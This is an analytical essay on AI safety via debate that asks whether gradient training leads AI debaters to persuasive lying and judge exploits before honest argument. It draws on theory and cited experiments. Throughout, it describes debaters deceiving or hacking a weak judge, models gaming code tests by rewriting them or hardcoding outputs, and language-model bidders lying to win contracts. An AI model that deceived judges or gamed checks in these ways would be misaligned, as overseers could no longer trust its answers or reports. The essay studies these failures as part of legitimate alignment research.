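# Whether gradient training of AI debaters finds persuasive lying before honest argument

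## How debaters are trained, and what "easier to find" means

AI safety via debate is a method for training AI models on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two models argue about a question, a judge who knows less than either of them decides who won, and training makes each model better at winning. The hope is that telling the truth is the best way to win, so that models trained to win will end up honest. Even if it is the best way, training may not find it. Training starts from the habits of an existing model and makes small changes that raise the win rate, rather than searching all possible arguments for the best one. Some arguments require little change from the starting model and others require a lot, and the honest ones may not be those that require little.

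### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sets out the rules. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so neither debater gains by going easy on the other. After training, users can skip the debate and take the opening answer.

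"AI safety via debate" uses the question of where to go on vacation as its running example. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. It follows only one line of objection and reply, so it stays short enough for a person to judge. The method depends on the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

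### From verdicts to updates

Policy gradients, a family of methods, are the usual way to train a language model on scores. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the loop. The model writes responses to prompts, often several per prompt, and a scorer grades each one. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make better-than-average responses more likely and worse-than-average ones less likely. A run repeats this over thousands of batches or more.

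In debate training, the judge grades the debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study on mathematics problems, took eight independent votes from the judge model on each debate. If six votes went to the debater that had written the solution, it received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. Suppose four attempts at one problem earn 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The average is 0.5, so the update pushes the model toward what it did in the first attempt and away from what it did in the last, and the middle two have no effect. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer to the problem, so the update reinforces whatever won the first attempt its votes, whether that was sound algebra or a confident tone. An argument that the model never writes gets no score, however good it would have been.

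*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses a different algorithm. It takes two speeches for the same side and shifts the model toward the one that left the judge more confident in that side. The same two limits apply.

Both teams used self-play, in which one model, or two copies of it, argues both sides. In the DeepMind study, the same weights played both roles under different instructions, and each role supplied roughly half of the training data. The opponent therefore improves along with the model, and a tactic that wins early in the run may stop winning later. Kenton and colleagues used a smaller, weaker model as the judge and froze it, meaning that they never updated its weights. Irving and colleagues also kept the judge fixed in their first experiment, reasoning that training it with the debaters would assume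 knowledge of the truth, which debate is supposed to do without. Any blind spot a frozen judge has at the start is still there at the end, and only the opponent's replies can make exploiting it less rewarding.

### Who chooses the position

In the original proposal each debater picks its own answer, so the rules never require anyone to lie. Many experiments assign the answers instead. Arnesen and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about short stories that the judge could not see in full. One debater had to defend the correct answer and the other had to defend the most tempting wrong one. Half the positions in training are therefore false by design, and the model practices defending them. An experiment like this can measure whether judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the truth, rises as the debaters improve. It cannot show a model giving up a falsehood for the truth,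 because the model doesn't choose which answer it defends.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared these assigned roles with open debate, where one debater argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other argues for the opposite answer. The 2026 mathematics study trained models in a related arrangement, where a proposer writes a solution of its own choosing and a critic attacks it. Because the proposer chooses its answer, training can raise or lower proposer accuracy, the share of the proposer's answers that are correct. It is the most important measure for anyone who will later use the answers without a debate.

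The critic has less freedom than the proposer. When the proposer earns *r*, the critic earns 1 − *r*, whether or not the proposer is right. In one of the prompts they tried, Kenton and colleagues told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. But if the critic confirms a correct solution and the judge believes it, the critic earns close to nothing. Whenever the proposer is right, the critic has the same incentives as a debater assigned the wrong side. A single run of this kind therefore trains one model under two different sets of incentives, and a finding about proposers may not apply to critics.

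### Ways to win without being right

A judge exploit is a tactic that wins whether or not the debater's position is true, and only some kinds of exploit are lies.

Rhetoric covers emphatic wording, appeals to authority and length. Honest debaters can use it too, for example by stating a correct solution emphatically. Training can reinforce rhetoric when judges favor it, and the judge in the DeepMind mathematics study was biased toward longer text. Rhetoric becomes lying when the emphatic claim is false, as when a critic calls a sound proof hopelessly incomplete.

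In the simplest case, the debater confidently asserts something false that the judge cannot check. A debater that is mistaken is not lying, but it receives the same reward as one that is.

Selective evidence is harder to classify. In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, two debaters looked at a handwritten digit and revealed it to the judge one pixel at a time. Neither could fake a pixel, but a dishonest debater could choose pixels that made a 4 look like a 9. In this report, honest argument excludes misleading by omission, so winning this way counts as persuasive lying, as does winning by false statements.

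A rule against false statements would still leave debaters considerable room to influence the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analysed a protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tests a disputed one only to within a tolerance. The debater can shift each report by less than the tolerance and still win. These shifts carry information about an unrelated matter, and the total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The result is theoretical, and the behaviour is milder than persuasive lying because the verdict stays correct. But it shows that a debater can influence what the judge believes even when its statements are accurate enough to pass the judge's test and the verdict is right.

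Judge hacking is a form of reward hacking in which debaters learn to exploit the judge, so their reward rises while correctness stalls or falls.

### Where training can come to rest

A narrower version of the vacation debate shows how a training run can end on a strategy that isn't the best one. A traveller asks whether they can go to Bali next month. Suppose the true answer is no, because the passport office needs eight weeks and has closed its expedited service. The proposer usually says "probably yes", which wins 40% of the time. An emphatic "of course, people do it every day" wins 60%. A bare "no" wins 20%, because the traveller wants to go. A "no" that cites the eight-week wait, the departure date and the closed service wins 90%.

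Small updates move this proposer from the mild yes to the emphatic yes, which is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it even though a distant strategy is better. The proposer would win less often if it toned the answer down or switched to a bare "no". An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither debater can gain by changing only its own. The emphatic yes is not part of one, because this proposer would gain a great deal by going straight to the fully argued "no". Training may still stop at the emphatic yes, because it does not make that jump. A model that began with a habit of quoting processing times would have reached the 90% argument in small steps. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends at that outcome, and the two models began in different basins.

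The win rates in the example hold for only one critic. In self-play the critic is also learning, so a local optimum can disappear during training, which can't happen when the objective is fixed. Once the critic learns to mention the passport office, the emphatic yes may drop from a 60% win rate to 10%, and then even a bare "no" is an improvement.

A plateau is a different kind of obstacle. Suppose a more stubborn traveller rejects every "no" that doesn't include all three facts. If the proposer writes eight versions, each with only one or two of the facts, all eight lose. None scores above the average, so the update has nothing to reinforce, even though one more sentence could win. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that when a model's responses to a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the expected update for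 that prompt vanishes, even if the reward is far below the best available. They found that this happens often in practice and makes learning extremely slow. The most promising remedy they tried was to train the model on good examples first. Arnesen and colleagues did this with transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates before any self-play. Such training also changes where self-play starts, and possibly which basin it starts in.

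Calling one strategy "easier to find" than another can therefore mean that training reaches it sooner, or that training ends at it from more starting points. One can be true without the other. For example, the emphatic yes might appear within a few updates in nearly every run, yet few runs might end there if critics reliably learn to punish it.

### Four claims that often run together

Arguments about whether debate "works" tend to slide between four statements:

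1. Winning lies exist. For some questions there is a false position, and an argument for it, that the judge will accept over the opponent's reply.
2. Honesty wins under optimal play, when both debaters argue as well as it is possible to argue.
3. Training meets honest argument before it meets judge exploits.
4. Training leaves a dishonest strategy once it has one.

Few people deny that lies can win debates. The debaters in the digit experiment were not trained. Their moves came from a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before each one, and the liar still won on 11.1% of images when each side revealed three pixels. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a more troubling kind of lie, the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can find with any feasible amount of computation. Under the classic rules,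 a debater who cannot point to the flaw loses, so even a careful judge would reward the lie.

Most of the theory is about optimal play. Irving and colleagues proved that debate between perfect players, before a judge who can only make quick checks, can decide every question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but possibly enormous time. They presented this as an analogy, and because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly from the start, it doesn't help predict what a model would learn first.

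Later protocols need less powerful debaters and give stronger guarantees. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) present a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the opponent does, for problems that break down into sub-claims without depending on any single one. In their example, Alice asserts that two thirds of the papers in a field support some claim, when a majority do not. She must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so if Bob picks at random among those she counted as support, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a misreported one. If the debate goes down three levels at that rate, the guaranteed chance of catching the lie in a single run is only 1 in 64, so the protocol runs many times. Honesty can therefore be the dominant strategy of the full protocol while a lie wins most of the single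 runs, and a trainer who rewarded single runs could be rewarding the lie almost as often as the truth. Li and colleagues remark that dominant-strategy equilibria are much easier to train toward than the weaker kind in earlier protocols, but their theorems do not cover training.

The real disagreement is over the two remaining claims, which concern training. Irving and colleagues, who invented debate, kept these claims separate from the theory, listing honest equilibria as one hope and the ability of gradient descent to find them as another. In OpenAI's web announcement of the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), the researchers wrote that self-play had worked well for Go and other games but that they had no theoretical guarantees about its performance. Buhl and colleagues make the same division in their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use. One premise is that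 training has reached an approximate equilibrium, and another is that the system makes few mistakes in such equilibria. They expect models to reach an approximate equilibrium with enough training, since good play earns reward. The main obstacle they see is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. A training plateau would also leave the model short of equilibrium, without any intent on its part.

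How much the order of discovery matters depends on whether debaters reliably abandon a dishonest strategy once opponents learn to answer it. If they do, finding the lie first wastes some computing time but does little other harm. If they do not, the training run may keep whichever strategy it reaches first.

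## The case that training is drawn toward honest argument

For debate to work as optimists hope, honesty must have a broad basin of attraction, meaning that training ends at honest argument from most starting points, including those where the debaters have already learned some effective lies. A proof that honesty wins under perfect play is not enough to show this.

Nobody seems to have defended the full claim that training draws AI debaters toward honest argument. Geoffrey Irving came close in a 2018 online discussion of the original debate proposal. He asked whether ties, in which both debaters open with the same true answer and the rest of the game no longer matters, were "some sort of attractor". Even if they are, training might be drawn toward agreement rather than truth, since debaters might have an incentive to give the same answer when it is slightly wrong.

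In the comments beneath *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020) went further, suggesting that a debater used to arguing honestly would have to "invent the whole art of lying in one gradient descent step" before it could benefit from lying. It would therefore stay in an honesty "basin" even if good lies existed. This is a reason to expect an honest debater to stay honest during training, but it leaves open how wide the basin is. Demski offered the argument as the best version of an intuition, and became less confident in debate after spelling it out.

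The phrase "broad basin of attraction" comes from *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017), which applied it to AI systems that help their overseers notice and correct mistakes. Such a system prefers to build successors that share the overseer's preferences, so it tends to repair its own small errors. In debate, by contrast, the pull toward honesty would have to come from win rates and work even on debaters with no interest in honesty. At least one essay, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, disputes the metaphor even for corrigibility.

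The argument for debate has to be assembled from five claims. Lies are harder to tell than to refute. Debaters are free to drop a losing lie. Self-play trains an opponent to expose whichever lie is currently winning. A habit of honesty works on every question, whereas a liar has to invent each lie and keep it consistent. Language models' earlier training already favours true statements. The first two claims mostly describe what good players would do, so on their own they support the conclusion that the optimum is honest. The further conclusion that this optimum has a wide basin, meaning that training reaches it from many starting points, depends on the other three, which concern the route that training takes.

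### Lying and refuting

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they treat whether it holds in any given setting as an empirical question. One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows why the claim is plausible. Suppose Alice says that there is one more prime below a million than there really is. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half, and at least one of those counts is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. Alice has to give another false count at each split, and Bob only has to identify it. The rules also help Bob, because one exposed flaw is enough to defeat an argument.

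This is a good reason to expect expert debaters to be honest, but a weaker reason to expect beginners to become honest. If Alice hides her extra prime at one number and Bob picks halves at random, he finds it about once in a million debates. If he picks the right half nine times in ten, he catches the lie in only 12% of debates, and if he picks it 99 times in 100, he catches it in 82%. Lying therefore usually fails against a nearly perfect Bob, but a beginner almost never wins this way, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. The example is harsh because the outcome depends on a single item.

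Irving and colleagues themselves had doubts about human judges, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion (belief bias). If Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. The researchers suggested remedies, such as a majority vote of several judges. They also predicted that skilled debaters would try to change the judge's bias directly, which helps the truth only if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify.

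The judge may also lack the concepts used in the debate. In another of the paper's examples, the debaters dispute one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. They can narrow the dispute to a small logical step, and the judge may be able to check its form without knowing what the words mean. The paper acknowledges that readers may be uneasy about this, and raises the question of whether a debater could introduce a flawed step that looks logical. Informal reasoning is even harder to judge, because much of it uses concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to mechanical checks.

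A commenter on Demski's essay pointed out that refuting a misleading argument often takes more words than making it, which favours the liar in a game of short statements.

### The 2018 digit experiment

Irving and colleagues reported one measurement that favours honesty. Their judge, a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six inked pixels picked at random, was 59.4% accurate. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%.

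Those results depend on a rule that the liar must name a false digit before the first pixel is revealed and stick to it. The set-up otherwise favored the liar, because the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any of them fooled the judge. Without the commitment rule, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, and could steer toward whichever one looked most promising as the pixels were revealed. The judge's accuracy then reached only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

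The lies that still worked under the stricter rule mostly involved 8s and 9s. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. The paper attributes this to another rule, which let players reveal only pixels with ink in them. An honest player therefore could not counter the lie by showing the judge the blank space where an 8 would have had a stroke.

Tree search chose the moves and the researchers assigned the sides, so the experiment is evidence about how well honesty does when both players are close to their best, but not about which strategies gradient training would find.

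### Freedom to drop a losing lie

Neither debater is forced to lie in the original debate game, unlike in a courtroom, where one side may have to defend a falsehood. Irving and colleagues hoped both debaters would end up competing to tell the truth convincingly.

A simple model shows how much this freedom does for training. Suppose a proposer argues honestly with probability *p* and lies otherwise, and let *H* and *L* be its current win rates when it does each. A policy-gradient update changes the log-odds of honesty, on average, in proportion to

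*p*(1 − *p*)(*H* − *L*).

The direction of training depends only on which kind of argument wins more often against the current critic and judge. If lying wins less often, training moves toward honesty, however much the proposer lied before. The speed also depends on the factor *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the proposer is honest half the time and about 0.01 when it is honest one time in a hundred, so the push is then about 25 times weaker. If the proposer never argues honestly, the factor is zero and there is no push.

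*H* is also the win rate of the proposer's current honest arguments, which may be much worse than the best available. The traveller who wanted to go to Bali rejected a bare "no" four times out of five, though it was true, so being free to answer honestly did not help that proposer until it could argue well for the true answer.

The critic is less free to be honest, since it earns nothing by agreeing. Demski wrote that a zero-sum debate is always supposed to contain a dishonest player, because if the proposer gives the best answer, the critic does best by finding a plausible lie. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that users could still rely on the proposer. That is a fair defence of the proposer's answers, but training will sometimes reward the critic for lying.

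Win-or-lose scoring also gives debaters in both roles an incentive to lie when they are behind. Irving and colleagues compare a debater in that position to a losing Go player who starts a large fight. The fight lowers the player's expected score but raises the chance of winning, and only winning counts. A lie that usually backfires can be worth trying for the same reason. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores as a possible remedy.

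A true answer also does not guarantee an honest argument for it. Holland and colleagues point out that many correct arguments may win for the same answer, so the debater can choose which to present, in what order, and how to frame them.

### Self-play as a curriculum

Training teaches a debater to stop lying only if lies lose debates, and self-play is supposed to make them lose. Irving and colleagues describe a natural curriculum in which both debaters start out playing randomly, so each at first needs only to beat a beginner, and each one's task gets harder as the other improves. When one debater finds a new lie that wins many debates, the other gets a large reward for learning to expose it.

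A made-up example shows how this could widen the basin. Suppose any argument wins 70% of the time if the critic has no convincing reply, and 10% if it has one. Early on, the critic finds convincing replies to 5% of lies and 10% of honest arguments, perhaps because the lies suit the judge's tastes. Lies then win 67% of the time and honest arguments 64%, so the proposer drifts toward lying. But a convincing reply raises the critic's chance of winning from 30% to 90%, and the more the proposer lies, the more practice the critic gets at answering lies. Once the critic can convincingly answer 30% of lies, they win only 52% of the time, and the proposer turns back toward honesty even though training found lying first.

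There is some evidence that language models adapt to each other in this way. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained an attacker to draw out harmful replies and, alongside it, a defender to avoid giving them. The defender did badly at first, then improved steadily as the attacker succeeded less often. A defender trained alone against fixed attacks learned faster and looked nearly perfect, but failed against other kinds of attack. This supports the idea that a model learns more from an opponent that adapts than from a fixed one. However, the defender only had to avoid harmful replies, which it can do without persuading anyone of a fact.

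In debate, the curriculum can teach the critic the wrong thing. A convincing false reply to an honest argument also lifts the critic from 30% to 90%, and if the proposer is mostly honest, honest arguments are most of what the critic practises on. Call the share of lies it can answer *c*, and the share of honest arguments it can answer *d*. With the numbers above, honesty's lead in win rate is 0.6 × (*c* − *d*). If both shares rise to 30%, the lead is zero, however much the critic has improved. (A critic that meets few lies may also forget how to answer them.)

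Irving and colleagues proposed raising *c* without raising *d* by letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it works. They wrote that this would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily trivial to refute before a judge.

*When Debate Fails* gives a reason not to assume that training will settle at the optimum. It used reinforcement learning to train agents on a protocol in which a prover argues for an answer through subclaims and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. Although the researchers carefully matched the rewards to the theory, the agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or collapsed into play that conveyed no information.

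### Which replies are harder to find

Demski and Shah argued about a question close to whether *c* stays above *d*. In his essay, Demski assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it that a human judge would accept. He then proposes a game that isn't zero-sum. A debater gains one point for an apparently decisive reply and loses two when the other side apparently defeats its argument. It can concede to stop losing points.

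Under these scores, exposing an opponent's lie earns one point, but you lose two if your opponent then lies again and talks the judge out of your correct objection. Exposing the lie is worthwhile only if your objection is more than twice as likely to succeed as that second lie. Demski concluded that lying must be more than twice as hard as telling the truth, and that this must hold even for the easiest lie, because a debater will choose that one. If it does hold, honesty can reinforce itself. When debaters seldom try to lie, those who expose lies face less risk of retaliation, which makes lying riskier still.

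Shah objected that if honest arguments also always have convincing but false rebuttals, debaters can rebut any argument and nothing in the game distinguishes the honest moves. No scoring rule that relies on the judge could then make honesty the only equilibrium. Shah therefore assumed that, for at least some honest arguments, debaters can't find a dishonest rebuttal that the judge would accept.

Demski accepted most of this and withdrew much of the case for the unusual scoring, but preferred the weaker assumption that convincing dishonest replies, even if they always exist, are harder to find during training than honest ones. Demski thought it prudent to suppose that everything has a persuasive answer among all possible strings of text, because there is no strong reason to think people are immune to such answers.

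In the model above, Shah's assumption keeps *d* below 100% however good the critic becomes, so honest arguments still win more often than lies that a strong critic can always answer. Demski's assumption requires only that *d* stay below *c* during training. It is more useful for arguing that a basin exists, because it is directly about what training finds. But under it, more training or a more capable model could remove the advantage that made the early part of the run honest. If both shares reach 100%, every argument wins 10% of the time and the proposer has no reason to prefer honest ones.

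Shah agreed that a difference in difficulty could support the claim that debate leads to honest policies in practice. Demski thought it would be hard to gain confidence in the assumptions behind such an argument. Neither measured the difference.

### Habits and starting points

Training on thousands of questions favors strategies that work across many of them. Working out the answer and reporting it is a single habit that helps in debates about primes or passports, so every batch can reinforce it. A particular lie about passport processing is useful for very little else. Gradient training could therefore find honest argument easily, even if each question also has a winning lie.

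Lying is also harder because liars have to keep their claims consistent. Irving and colleagues tried a game in which two people describe a photograph to a judge who cannot see it, and each may reveal a single pixel. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle is centred on a cat's green eye. Bob, who has claimed the picture shows a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob needs another explanation. In informal play, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie, while the honest player only had to look at the picture.

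However, a single rhetorical habit can also work for every question. A debater can sound certain about primes or passports without inventing anything new for each question, and without telling a detailed story that someone could show to be false. The argument from habits is therefore a reason to expect training to steer away from elaborate lies, but a much weaker reason to expect it to steer away from a confident manner.

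*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that dishonest habits do carry over. Language models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, with GPT-4o playing the client. After a session, each bidder reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions, guided toward honesty, toward deception, or not at all. With no guidance, and no mention of deception in the task, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, while the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. The researchers then tested strategies developed in one scenario on nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won every time with deceptive strategies, whereas Qwen won 67% of the time with its honesty-guided strategy.

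The comparison is flawed in several ways. By the auditing model's count, Gemini and Kimi still made more than five deceptive claims per session under honesty guidance, so even the "honest" strategies involved some deception. The bidders also rewrote prompts rather than updating weights. Most importantly, each bidder's real costs and abilities were private, so a rival could challenge a false claim but not check it. This made lying easier than refuting a lie in this game. The study is therefore good evidence that deception transfers when nobody can expose it, but weaker evidence about debaters who can see the same facts.

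Ying and colleagues' study also counts against the hope that language models begin on the honest side. The hope is reasonable because developers train these models to give accurate answers before any debate begins, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found an advantage for models arguing the side they already believed. In terms of the formula above, such a model would start with a fairly high *p* and perhaps a higher *H*. But in the study's single-bid sessions, before any rewriting, the six models were told to win the contract, with no mention of deception, and they stated at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of cases. A model that answers users' questions truthfully may start out less honest when its task is to beat a rival.

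A model can also know the truth without being able to argue for it. Buhl and colleagues note that models acquire much of their knowledge as heuristics, rules of thumb picked up from many examples, and that turning this knowledge into deductive argument might require very large trees of subclaims. Similarly, an experienced researcher may correctly sense that an experiment will fail without being able to explain why in terms an outsider would accept. A debater in that position would start training with the right answer but lose when arguing for it. Buhl and colleagues list training stopping in a local minimum as one way their safety case could fail, and report no good evidence against this possibility.

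## The case that training finds judge exploits first

The case that training finds judge exploits first rests on the fact that a policy-gradient update can only reinforce arguments the model already writes, and it has the most effect on the ones the model writes often. A complete and correct argument may be the best strategy available, but a confident tone probably appears far more often in a starting model's speeches, so training has many more chances to reward it. Kenton and colleagues hold a version of this view. They think debate training with current models and protocols ends in judge hacking by default, unless the trainer restricts what the players can do. They also write that they have no detailed explanation of why and when hacking sets in, though a small model suggests one.

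### How a worse strategy can grow faster

A softmax policy gives each strategy a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Suppose a proposer has a few ways to argue. Let *p*ᵢ be how often it uses strategy *i*, *r*ᵢ how often that strategy wins, and *r̄* its average win rate over everything it does. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the exact gradient for this case. Each update changes the score of strategy *i* in proportion to

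*p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*).

The part in brackets is positive for any strategy that wins more often than average. The factor *p*ᵢ appears because the proposer gets feedback on a strategy only when it uses that strategy.

Suppose a proposer has three strategies. It can argue carefully for the correct answer, citing every fact the judge needs, and win 90% of the time. It can use an exploit, such as a confident falsehood, and win 80% of the time. Or it can argue in its ordinary way, truthfully but with little detail, and win 50% of the time. The table shows the push on each strategy at the start of training and later, once the proposer mostly uses the exploit.

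| Strategy | Win rate | Share at start | Push at start | Share later | Push later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful correct argument | 0.9 | 0.01 | +0.0037 | 0.01 | +0.0010 |
| Exploit | 0.8 | 0.10 | +0.0266 | 0.98 | +0.0020 |
| Ordinary argument | 0.5 | 0.89 | −0.0303 | 0.01 | −0.0030 |

The average win rate at the start is 0.534. Careful argument exceeds that average by more than the exploit does, but the proposer uses the exploit ten times as often, so the exploit's score rises about seven times as fast. With exact gradients and a step size of one, the exploit makes up half of all arguments after about 25 updates. Careful argument also gains at first, reaching about 2%, because both strategies are replacing the ordinary one. It then falls to about 0.4% and becomes the majority only after roughly 3,000 updates from the start of training.

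The earlier two-way formula for honesty and lying gives the same result. Nearly all the honest arguments here are sketchy, so honest arguments win about 50% of the time on average, while the exploit wins 80%. Training therefore moves toward lying, even though the best strategy is honest.

The starting shares are invented, and the result depends on them. If careful argument began at 10% and the exploit at 1%, careful argument's score would rise about fourteen times as fast as the exploit's. But one reason to expect shares like the original ones is that a careful argument needs several things to be right at once, while a model can sound certain without any facts. If the argument takes four facts, and the model includes each about a third of the time, independently, all four appear together in only about 1% of attempts.

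### Why this is a plateau

In the later state, the push on careful argument is less than a third of what it was at the start, and the exploit's score is still rising twice as fast. That calculation uses exact gradients, but real training estimates them from samples. With careful arguments at a 1% share, 92% of batches of eight would contain none. A careful argument that wins earns the same reward as a winning exploit. Its only advantage is that it wins nine times in ten instead of eight, and a person would need about 200 debates of each kind to establish that difference reliably. Producing 200 careful arguments would take about 20,000 attempts.

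Even so, this proposer is on a plateau, not at a local optimum. If it moved one percentage point of its arguments from the exploit to careful argument, its win rate would rise by 0.001. The gradient therefore points toward careful argument, but the signal is very weak. Mei and colleagues proved that training with the exact gradient eventually reaches the best strategy from any starting point.

Training can take a very long time to reach the best action. In one of the researchers' examples, three actions give rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When their starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, training was close to the best action within 100 updates. When the researchers swapped the first two probabilities, so that the best action started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, training took more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action.

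Mei and Osband (2026) explain in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that the worst action causes much of the delay. As long as the proposer still argues badly now and then, the bad arguments lower its average, so the exploit counts as better than average and its score keeps rising. Almost nothing slows that rise, because the proposer uses the exploit nearly all the time, while the best strategy's score rises slowly because the proposer rarely uses it. By the condition in both papers, careful argument in the example starts to gain on a dominant exploit only when it is 1.5 times as common as ordinary argument. At the start of training, it is 89 times rarer. An exploit that works almost as well as honesty is harder to leave than a mediocre one. If the exploit won 88% of the time instead of 80%, careful argument would have to be 9.5 times as common as ordinary argument before it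 started to gain.

According to *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024), training with sampled gradients is still guaranteed to succeed eventually. But it has the same plateaus and sensitivity to a bad start as training with exact gradients.

### How rare is too rare

These theorems concern a few separate actions, each with its own score. Experiments suggest that rarity also matters in language models, although their results differ on how firm a limit it sets.

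*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest test. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on text puzzles in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A player should switch tools after the key fails twice. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed that switch, then applied reinforcement learning. The model made a group of attempts at each puzzle, and the update compared each attempt with the group's average.

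When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 relevant decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 in 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it, and training cut the model's already small probability of choosing the better tool by between a quarter and a half. Success was predicted by the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. When that number was about 35, a run had an even chance of learning the switch. But when the researchers raised the budget four- or eightfold, 15 of 20 runs learned the rare switch.

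In the debate example, about 7% of groups of eight would contain a careful argument that wins, so a run would need about 500 groups to produce 35 such groups. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the threshold of 35 is specific to the puzzles. There, the key never worked when a lock had changed, so a win with the hammer stood out. In the debate example, a careful argument has to stand out in a group where most of the exploits also win.

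*Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger model, Qwen3-8B, which researchers trained on physics problems where a familiar formula stops applying. Reinforcement learning taught it all 10 of the physical mechanisms that it already got right in more than 10% of attempts, but only 6 of the 32 that it got right in fewer than 0.5%. In this case, neither more training nor a different reward extended what reinforcement learning could teach. Practice on the model's own solutions, written with the correct formula supplied, helped. This is another reason to show debaters good arguments before self-play begins.

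According to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), reinforcement learning can teach even behaviours that the starting model almost never shows, if the reward is correct and dense enough to give useful feedback on partial progress. A debate judge's verdict fits these conditions poorly, because it usually arrives once, at the end, and an exploit is by definition a case where the verdict does not track the truth.

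Exploits that are common at the start of training also do not always take over first. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which models could earn full reward on programming problems either by solving them or by cheating. Models that cheated more before training did not necessarily reach the point where half of all attempts were cheating any sooner, and the timing varied between runs with identical settings. In one of the two set-ups, the models at first often wrote faulty programs that happened to pass the visible tests and only rarely wrote programs with the expected outputs typed in, but the rarer exploit came to dominate.

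Other patterns in those runs do fit the argument. Cheating took over earlier when the model made more attempts at each problem, which gave it more chances to find a rare cheat. It also took over earlier when the easy problems came first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order left the hard problems together at the end, where correct solutions were too scarce to compete with cheating. Debate is meant for questions where correct arguments are hard to produce, so they could normally be just as scarce in debate training.

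A model's starting habits also affect which exploit it learns. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, usually by altering the problem, and its cheating rate peaked at about 60%. A 7-billion-parameter model began cheating only after fine-tuning on examples, but its rate then reached about 96%, and it always cheated by rewriting the test so that it passed.

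All of this evidence comes from tasks without an opposing debater. In most of it, each behaviour also has a single frequency across all problems, as in the three-strategy model. But *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can lead a model to use different strategies for different problems. A proposer might therefore learn to argue carefully on topics where it already has the facts and bluff on the rest.

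### What could turn the plateau into a trap

On a plateau, patience is enough in principle. Three features of real training could make the exploit a permanent resting place.

Training may fail to recover if exploration is limited. The proof that it always recovers assumes that the debater always has some chance of trying the best strategy and that training continues indefinitely. A real run has a limited budget and may end before the debater has tried the best strategy often enough. Mei and colleagues also describe a trap that exists even with exact gradients. If training never visits some situations, a policy that is wrong in those situations can be stable because the gradient doesn't correct it. For example, a debater that trains only on questions with short answers could keep bluffing on questions with long ones.

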